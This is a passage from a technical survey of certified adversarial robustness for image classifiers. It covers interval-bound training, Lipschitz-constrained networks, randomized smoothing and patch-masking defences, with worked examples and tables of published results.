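minimise, over the weights, the average over training images of [ max of loss(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ].

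Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would need it for every image at every step. Developers therefore use values on either side of it:

loss on an attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from interval bounds.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand value. Certified training, in its original form, minimises the right-hand one.

The small network from the previous section shows what this does. Give its two ReLUs an adjustable weight w:

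y = 1.5 − w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The true lead is never below 1.5 − w, but interval arithmetic guarantees only that it is at least 1.5 − 2w. At w = 1, an attack reduces the lead to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47, while the interval bound is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. Training on the interval loss reduces w. Once w is below 0.75, the interval bound is positive, which proves the property without splitting.

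The network is in fact robust for every w up to 1.5, so training that requires an interval proof excludes half of the robust choices. If a steeper function fit the data best, such as one with w = 1.2, the network would have to fit the data badly for the interval proof to succeed.

Interval training is also unstable at first. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced it for robust classifiers, had to increase the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Gowal's group also began with the ordinary loss and shifted the weight to the interval loss as the radius grew.

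Training with CROWN's linear limits has so far consistently worked worse than training with intervals, even though CROWN's limits are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports one explanation from earlier research, that tighter limits produce a loss that changes more abruptly as the weights change. Training follows the slope of the loss in small steps, so a smoother loss can be more useful even when it is built on looser limits.

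### Mixing attacks and bounds

Most current methods use both sides of the inequality. The simplest, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α)·(loss on an attacked image) + α·(loss from interval bounds).

Training with this loss is adversarial training when α = 0 and pure interval training when α = 1. In the example, at w = 1 and α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.52. De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if it moves continuously from the attacked value to the bound as α rises from 0 to 1 and never decreases. SABR, another member of the family, computes interval bounds over a smaller box around an attacked image.

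A mixed loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier provides the proof after training. Mixing can work because, with this verifier, the network no longer has to be simple enough for interval arithmetic alone to certify.

Melis and colleagues tested eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 for their mixed loss on TinyImageNet. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly and was still easy enough to verify. Once α fell below a certain value, certified accuracy dropped sharply.

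Even a weight of α = 1% on the bound can have a strong effect, because the interval loss can rise faster than the attacked loss. In the two-ReLU example at w = 1, a small increase in w raises the interval loss 3.3 times as fast as the attacked loss, and the ratio is probably much larger in a network with seven layers.

### How much the networks can prove

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and submitted them to the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report how they did when α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

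| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
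| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers, wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out. Those attempts alone would take one machine almost 35 days.

The wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 gained 1.83 points of standard accuracy and lost 5.76 points of certified accuracy. It may well still be more robust than the narrower network and only harder to verify, because the verifier timed out on some images and left them undecided. Depending on how many of those images are robust, the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower one.

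At 8/255 the timeouts are almost equal, so they are less likely to explain the wider network's loss of 0.89 points. Random variation between training runs could account for part of that loss. When De Palma trained networks repeatedly by a similar method at this radius, the 95% confidence interval for the average of six runs was about ±0.4 points.

The radius affects accuracy far more than the width does. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the narrower network's standard accuracy by 26 points and its certified accuracy by 31. The loss of accuracy is much smaller for handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, Melis and colleagues trained a network with 99.25% standard and 98.53% certified accuracy. Their adversarially trained network for the same task was only 0.22 points more accurate on unaltered digits.

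### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are accurate, but verifiers cannot prove that they are robust. De Palma and Melis and colleagues therefore both tried distillation, using an adversarially trained network as the teacher for a network that a verifier can certify. Ordinary distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs, which contain more information than a label alone.

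De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal values just before the last layer, on attacked images and, to some extent, over the interval bounds. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the noise. CC-Dist also helped on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, though certified accuracy there was still only 14.12%.

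AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, has the student imitate the teacher's output probabilities and keeps the teacher away from the bounds:

loss = (1 − α)·(mismatch between the teacher's probabilities on x and the student's on an attacked x′) + α·(loss from interval bounds).

The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student's loss from this term is smallest when its cat score leads its dog score by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08. With only the label "cat", a larger lead always reduces the loss further. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother. It may also keep the weights smaller, and so the intervals narrower, although their experiments don't isolate that effect.

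The table compares these methods with earlier ones. Each cell gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy. All the networks had the same basic seven-layer design, but verification time limits varied.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss only, CTBENCH | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
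| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the first four methods in every column, but it leads CC-Dist by less than half a point each time. Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, with their own teacher, where AD-CERT led by 5.40 points at 2/255. Most of that lead comes from CC-Dist scoring 59.80% when they trained it, compared with 64.60% when De Palma did. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap.

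The last row uses MTL-IBP without a teacher, and at 2/255 it still beats both distillation methods on standard and certified accuracy. Compared with MTL-IBP in CTBENCH, it gains about three to five points of standard accuracy in each column and loses no certified accuracy.

This fits the main argument of Kaulen and colleagues, that researchers have been comparing badly tuned methods. Each method can produce networks ranging from accurate but hard to certify to less accurate but easier to certify, and most papers report a single point on that range. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to tune all of a method's settings together and compared the best trade-offs it found. Most methods did better than their published results, and recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially at large radii. No method was best in every case. SABR generally did best when standard accuracy had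 priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

At 8/255, progress across the whole family seems to have stalled. Certified accuracy in the table rises only from 35.28% with pure interval training to 35.84% with AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues list one network that does clearly better at this radius, SortNet, with 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy. SortNet does not use ReLUs, and its design limits how fast its outputs can change. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. However, SortNet is not a general solution, because it certifies only 56.94% at 2/255.

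### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

SortNet belongs to a separate line of research, in which the proof of robustness follows from the network's architecture. A network's Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If we know K, we can derive a certificate in a few lines. Most networks of this type use ℓ2 distance.

Let m be the true label's lead over the runner-up on image x, and suppose someone moves the image by a distance r. The list of scores, treated as a point in space, then moves by at most K·r. A movement of that length does the most damage if it is split equally between lowering the true label's score and raising the rival's. Each score then changes by K·r/√2, so the lead shrinks by 2·K·r/√2 = √2·K·r. The label cannot change as long as this is less than m, which means that the network is robust for every

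r < m / (√2·K).

Suppose K = 1 and the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and 0.9 for "truck". The lead is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/1.414 = 0.42. "Truck" is further behind, so it needs no separate check. The calculation takes one run of the network and one division, with no splitting and no timeouts.

Researchers commonly report results at ℓ2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. The example is certified at the smaller radius but not at the larger, which would need a lead above 1.41. A radius of 1 allows someone to change a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, each value moves by only about two-thirds of a step, whereas an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to move by up to eight steps. Percentages for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ therefore can't be compared directly.

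### Orthogonal layers

A good value for K is hard to find. The standard method multiplies together the constants of all the layers, which never underestimates K but can greatly overestimate it. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave every point where it was, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 2 × 2 = 4. After ten such pairs, the product is over a million, and the certified radius is a million times too small.

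Scaling every layer down until its Lipschitz constant is 1 makes the product of the constants 1, but it also shrinks the other direction by a factor of four at each layer, so whatever the network had encoded in that direction almost disappears.

Orthogonal layers avoid both problems. A matrix is orthogonal if it rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) sends the point (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which is also at distance 1 from the origin. A stack of any number of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The non-linear steps should not discard distances either, so ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to zero, is a poor choice. Taking absolute values works better because it keeps the length of the vector.

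Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which is one reason networks trained this way stayed small. In 2023, Kai Hu and others introduced LiResNet to bring Lipschitz-based certificates to ImageNet. It estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block of layers and adds a penalty to the loss when the product of these constants grows, instead of keeping the matrices orthogonal.

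*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the matrices orthogonal by changing them only through small rotations. Computing a rotation exactly requires an infinite series, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on, but the steps are so small that the first few terms are usually enough. In two dimensions, a rotation of 0.01 radians computed from the first three terms stretches lengths by about one part in 800 million. These errors add up over many steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

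Hu and colleagues also had to give up convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that if a filter acts on one channel, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign, which rules out blurs and edge detectors. LipNeXt instead shifts a fraction of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes the results with orthogonal matrices. When the researchers removed the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

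The rounding problem from the previous section also applies here, because K = 1 holds only for exactly orthogonal matrices. The largest ImageNet networks have 32 blocks with three orthogonal factors each. If every factor stretched some direction by 0.1% and the errors combined in the worst way, K would be about 1.10 and the true radius would be 9% smaller than the certified one. Anyone relying on such a certificate would want to calculate K from measurements of the finished matrices.

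### LipNeXt and the question of scale

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with LiResNet, LiResNet++ (LiResNet's 2024 successor) and BRONet (a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues that is also built from orthogonal layers) on ImageNet. Some of these networks also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

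| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
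| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The researchers trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius, so its two columns come from different networks. No single network has both 57.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

A network with two billion parameters can be certified because computing the certificate takes no longer than making an ordinary prediction. That size is remarkable next to the competition's image transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The gain in certified accuracy is more modest. At radius 1, LipNeXt beats LiResNet by 8.2 points with about 39 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, it beats the better BRONet by half a point with 23 times as many.

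The models in these comparisons differ in both size and design, so the researchers also tested LipNeXt alone at different sizes, using 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a radius of 1. Widening the layers to take the model from about 64 million parameters to a billion raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then slipped to 26.8% with 128.

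So certified accuracy improves with scale, at least in width, but standard accuracy improved faster. In the same widening experiment, standard accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and the gap between the two measures grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points. The share of correct answers that were provably robust hardly changed, rising from 57% to 58%. Widening the network produces more certified images mainly because the network classifies more images correctly.

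The amount of training data also limits how much a larger network helps. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images than ImageNet, Hu and colleagues increased LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters. Standard accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the network's robustness on its training images did not carry over to new ones. When they added generated images to the training data, the 256-million-parameter network reached 54.9% at that radius, and doubling its size added only 0.9 points.

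Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points without making the network larger. That gain is almost as large as the 3.6-point lead of the largest LipNeXt over the BRONet trained without generated images. LipNeXt's ImageNet networks did not use generated images, so they might also improve without getting larger.

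## Guarantees obtained by querying the model: noise and masking

Verifiers and Lipschitz certificates both depend on a network's weights, so they limit its size or design. Other certificates treat the model as a black box. They use only the labels it returns for altered copies of an input, so the model can be any size. The guarantee applies to a new classifier that queries the original model many times and combines the labels.

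### Randomized smoothing

The best-known method of this kind is randomized smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a defence with a proof of robustness, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that such a proof can guarantee.

The method starts with any classifier, which they call the base classifier. A program adds random noise to every colour value of an image, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels the noisy copy, and the program repeats this with fresh noise many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the base classifier is most likely to return for a noisy copy. If that label has probability p, the answer stays the same for every change to the image with an ℓ2 size below

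R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the area under the bell curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so a label with only half of the votes gets no certified radius. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the certified radius is about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst possible base classifier. An attack of size r moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by r. Of all the classifiers that give the winning label a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. To give the label its share p, this boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image, or 1.16 in the example. After an attack of size 0.5, the boundary is still 0.66 away and the label keeps 91% of the votes. After an attack of size 1.16, it keeps exactly half. Any real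 network with the same p does at least as well. The formula can't be improved without knowing more than p, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same p and fails just beyond R.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to a 224 by 224 colour image moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them.

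### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p, which exceeds the true p in at most 0.1% of runs. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the limit is just over 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16 again.

The number of votes also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however robust the classifier is. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and a million would give only 4.35σ.

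Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the time, and the researchers tested 500 pictures. Certifying every frame from a camera that sends 30 frames a second would take three million model calls a second. Getting a label without a certificate takes far fewer calls. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving the image almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. This is a problem for any system with no fallback when the classifier abstains.

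At the remaining error probability of 0.1% per certificate, an hour of video (108,000 frames) could contain about 108 false certificates, a concern for a critical system. Reducing that probability to one in a billion with the same 100,000 votes lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. The camera would then produce at most one false certificate in about 9,000 hours on average. A false certificate does no harm unless someone attacks that frame with a change that the classifier cannot withstand. A far more common problem is that a picture has no useful certificate, or has one for the wrong label. At a radius of 0.5, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet and a standard accuracy of 67%.

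### Removing the noise first

The proof holds for any base classifier, so developers can put a denoiser, a model designed to restore the clean picture, in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the two together as the base classifier. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with denoisers they trained for the purpose, and reached a certified accuracy of 33% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead. Diffusion models learn to generate pictures by removing noise of many strengths, so the researchers only had to find the setting that matched σ. They combined a published diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a published classifier of 305 million and trained neither further. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet.

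| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier result that Carlini and colleagues list | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The gain is large at small radii but disappears at large ones. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds details that weren't in the original and produces a realistic image of something else. For the same reason, they ran the denoiser only once per noisy copy. Running it in many small steps, as is usual for generating images, gave sharper images that the classifier labelled correctly less often.

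Part of the gain may come from the classifier, which was trained on more images than its competitors. The researchers checked this on CIFAR-10, using a classifier and a denoiser trained only on that dataset. Without further training, the pair certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, slightly below the best earlier methods. After the researchers briefly trained the classifier on denoised images, the pair certified 63.8%, more than any earlier method in their comparison. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, refined this training by leaving out denoised images that seem to show invented content. He reports the best results among denoising methods at every radius, achieved by adjusting about 1% of the classifier's parameters.

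At radius 1, Carlini's group certified more than twice as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt, the largest of the Lipschitz networks. But their method runs the model on 10,000 noisy copies of each image, while LipNeXt needs only one run, and their certificates have a small probability of being wrong.

### A noise level for each image

Smoothing with one fixed σ forces a compromise, because stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes the object harder to recognise. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 88.6% without smoothing, 82.8% with σ = 0.25 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0.

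An obvious remedy is to choose σ separately for each picture, but this breaks the proof, because an attacker could alter the picture so that the program picks a different σ, and the certificate for the first σ would no longer apply. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) solves this by smoothing twice. A first smoothed classifier picks the picture's noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Because this classifier is smoothed, it has a radius within which its choice of σ cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the picture using that σ and has its own radius. The system is robust up to the smaller of the two radii. If the choice of σ is stable up to 0.9 and the label up to 1.16, the certified radius is 0.9.

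Each stage gets half of the permitted error, 0.05%, and the total is at most 0.1% even if the two errors are related. Splitting the error barely reduces the radius, which falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267 in one of the researchers' examples. The extra vote makes certification slower, at an average of 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies per vote. Accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy on unaltered pictures. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the picture.

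| ImageNet | Further training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | no | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | no | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual | no | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multiscale | yes | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | yes | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The results on CIFAR-10 cover a wider range of radii:

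| CIFAR-10 | Further training | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | no | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | no | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | no | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 4.89% | 2.15% |
| Multiscale | yes | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 5.31% | 2.34% |
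| Dual | yes | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 6.65% | 3.14% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, Multiscale is 8.2 points ahead.

The dual method does less well against fixed noise. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 beats it at every radius up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 beats it at 2.0, although neither fixed system had further training. Someone who knew which radius mattered would do better with the right fixed σ, but the dual method is useful for getting reasonable certificates at several radii from a single system. On CIFAR-10, it has the best results in the table from radius 1.75 upwards, though the further training may explain some of that lead.

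Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. That protects against a mistake in the theorem but not in the program that applies it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports a mistake of the second kind in the published code of another method, AuditVotes, which discards the base classifier's low-confidence votes. The proof requires the probability that a noisy copy both passes this filter and gets the winning label. The code instead computes the winning label's share of the votes that passed.

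If 60,000 of 100,000 copies pass and the classifier labels 59,400 of those "cat", the code would use a probability of about 0.99, which gives a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5. The proof supports a probability of only about 0.594, which gives a radius of 0.12. The program would show no sign of trouble, and an attack would be unlikely to expose the error unless the classifier is fragile at distances between those two radii.

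### Stopping early

Much recent work tries to reduce the number of calls to the model. Most pictures don't need 100,000 votes, but a program can't simply stop as soon as the count is high enough for a certificate. Lucky streaks would then raise the error probability above the stated 0.1%.

*Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein, 2026) uses a running score called an E-process, which stays valid no matter when the program stops. It works like a series of fair bets. To show that p is above 0.9, for example, the program starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets all of it that the next copy will get the winning label. Each winning bet multiplies the money by 1/0.9, so if p were really 0.9 or less, the program could not expect to make a profit. The chance that it would ever turn one unit into 1,000 is then at most 0.1%. If the money reaches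 1,000, the program can stop and certify. With unanimous votes this takes 66 copies, and at σ = 0.5 it certifies a radius of 0.64.

Betting everything is a bad strategy when votes are not unanimous, because one loss leaves nothing to bet. Cullen's group therefore trained a small model to predict the likely vote for each picture, and based the bets on its predictions. A poor prediction wastes calls but doesn't invalidate the certificate. The group reports using 20 times fewer samples than traditional methods. If those methods need 100,000 calls per picture, this one needs 5,000, and the camera would still need 150,000 a second. A developer who needs only a small radius could stop sooner.

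Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the model's output probabilities. They report that this cuts the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold and that their method needs no training on noisy images. This is progress, but an accurate model that barely runs in real time would still be too slow with even a hundred extra calls.

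### Masking out a patch

Smoothing protects against small changes spread over the whole picture. An attacker in the street is more likely to put a sticker on a sign, which can change a few pixels by any amount. Researchers call this an adversarial patch. A 32 by 32 pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 picture and can change it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 55, far more than any radius in the tables above.

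*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches by covering parts of the picture. It uses a grid of 36 overlapping square masks, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture.

In the first round the program makes 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask, and runs the classifier on each. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each copy that received a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all 36 doubly masked copies get that same minority label, the program returns it. If they don't, the program moves on to the next minority copy. If no copy passes this test, the program returns the majority label.

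The proof requires one condition, which a tester can check on a clean test picture with a known label. The classifier must label the picture correctly under every pair of masks. There are 666 different combinations to try, counting those in which both masks are in the same place. If the condition holds, no patch can make the program return a wrong label, because each way of doing so fails:

- All 36 labels in the first round can't agree on a wrong answer, because one mask hides the patch and that copy gets the right label.
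- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch, and that copy gets the right label too.
- The program can't fall back on a wrong majority label. The copy whose first mask hides the patch would then hold a minority label, and all 36 of its doubly masked versions would confirm it.

The argument uses no probabilities and assumes nothing about how the classifier works. It also holds against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

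With a vision transformer as the classifier, Xiang and colleagues measured the following:

| Images and patch size | Standard accuracy without defence | Standard accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% of pixels | 84.8% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 84.8% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.3% |
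| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The defence lowers standard accuracy by at most one percentage point. The best earlier method for 2% patches on ImageNet had 54.6% standard accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. Most earlier defences used networks in which each internal value depends on only a small part of the image, so that a patch could corrupt only a few values. However, such networks classify less accurately.

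A clean picture usually needs only the 36 calls of the first round, or somewhat more if a few copies disagree. An attack can make the program run most of the second round, with more than a thousand calls. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. With fewer and larger masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions about the patch. The proof no longer applies if the real patch is larger than the developers assumed. For a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy is 20.5%. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, the program certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the pixels, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two separate 1% squares. An attacker using two stickers is a realistic threat that the single-square figure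 doesn't cover.

Like any certified accuracy, these percentages are measured on labelled test pictures. Xiang and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for any individual picture the model receives in use.

Later methods keep the two rounds of masking. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) presents better ways to train the classifier to cope with masks. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies masks to values inside the network as well as to the picture, so the program doesn't have to run the whole network for every mask. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the proof to classifiers that assign several labels to one picture, such as "car" and "bicycle", and still ranks PatchCleanser as the best defence for single labels.

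### Why noise and masks differ in what they take away

The ImageNet results for the two methods come from different classifiers, so it is fairest to compare each result with its classifier's accuracy without the defence.

| Guarantee | Standard accuracy before | Standard accuracy after | Certified accuracy | Usual calls per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 (Carlini and colleagues) | 88.6% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 10,000 |
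| ℓ2 radius 1.0 (Carlini and colleagues) | 88.6% | 77.1% | 54.3% | 10,000 |
| ℓ2 radius 2.0 (Carlini and colleagues) | 88.6% | 60.0% | 29.5% | 10,000 |
| One square patch, 2% (Xiang and colleagues) | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 666 |

The patch can change the picture far more than an ℓ2 attack of size 2, yet protecting against it lowers standard accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 28.6 for the ℓ2 attack. This is because a patch has a limited number of possible positions, and 36 masks are enough to cover them all. Each mask leaves most of the picture intact, so the classifier can still recognize it. A small ℓ2 change can involve every pixel, so masking can't remove it. Smoothing has to add enough noise to obscure the change, and that noise also obscures the picture.

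The loss of accuracy that comes with a proof depends on which changes the proof covers and on whether a defence can remove them without removing much else. Masking mostly preserves standard accuracy, but it certifies a smaller share of its correct answers, about 74% in the patch experiment compared with 86% for smoothing at radius 0.5. The share is smaller because on many pictures some pair of masks hides the object or misleads the classifier.

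The noise and masking guarantees can't replace each other. Masking doesn't protect against a faint pattern over the whole picture, because part of the pattern remains whichever region is masked. A noise certificate with radius 0.5 doesn't cover changing even one colour value from black to full brightness. A developer also can't simply add the two guarantees together, because they apply to different classifiers, one that votes over noisy copies of the picture and one that compares masked copies.

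## Theoretical reasons why guarantees may cost accuracy

Masking against small patches lowers standard accuracy by at most one point, but certified training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lowers it by more than 30 points on CIFAR-10. Theorists have proposed several explanations for such losses. Accuracy and robustness may conflict on the task itself, in which case no better method will remove the loss. Robustness may require more training data or a larger network. Or an accurate and robust network may exist, but the available proof methods can't show that it is robust.

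### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a task on which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

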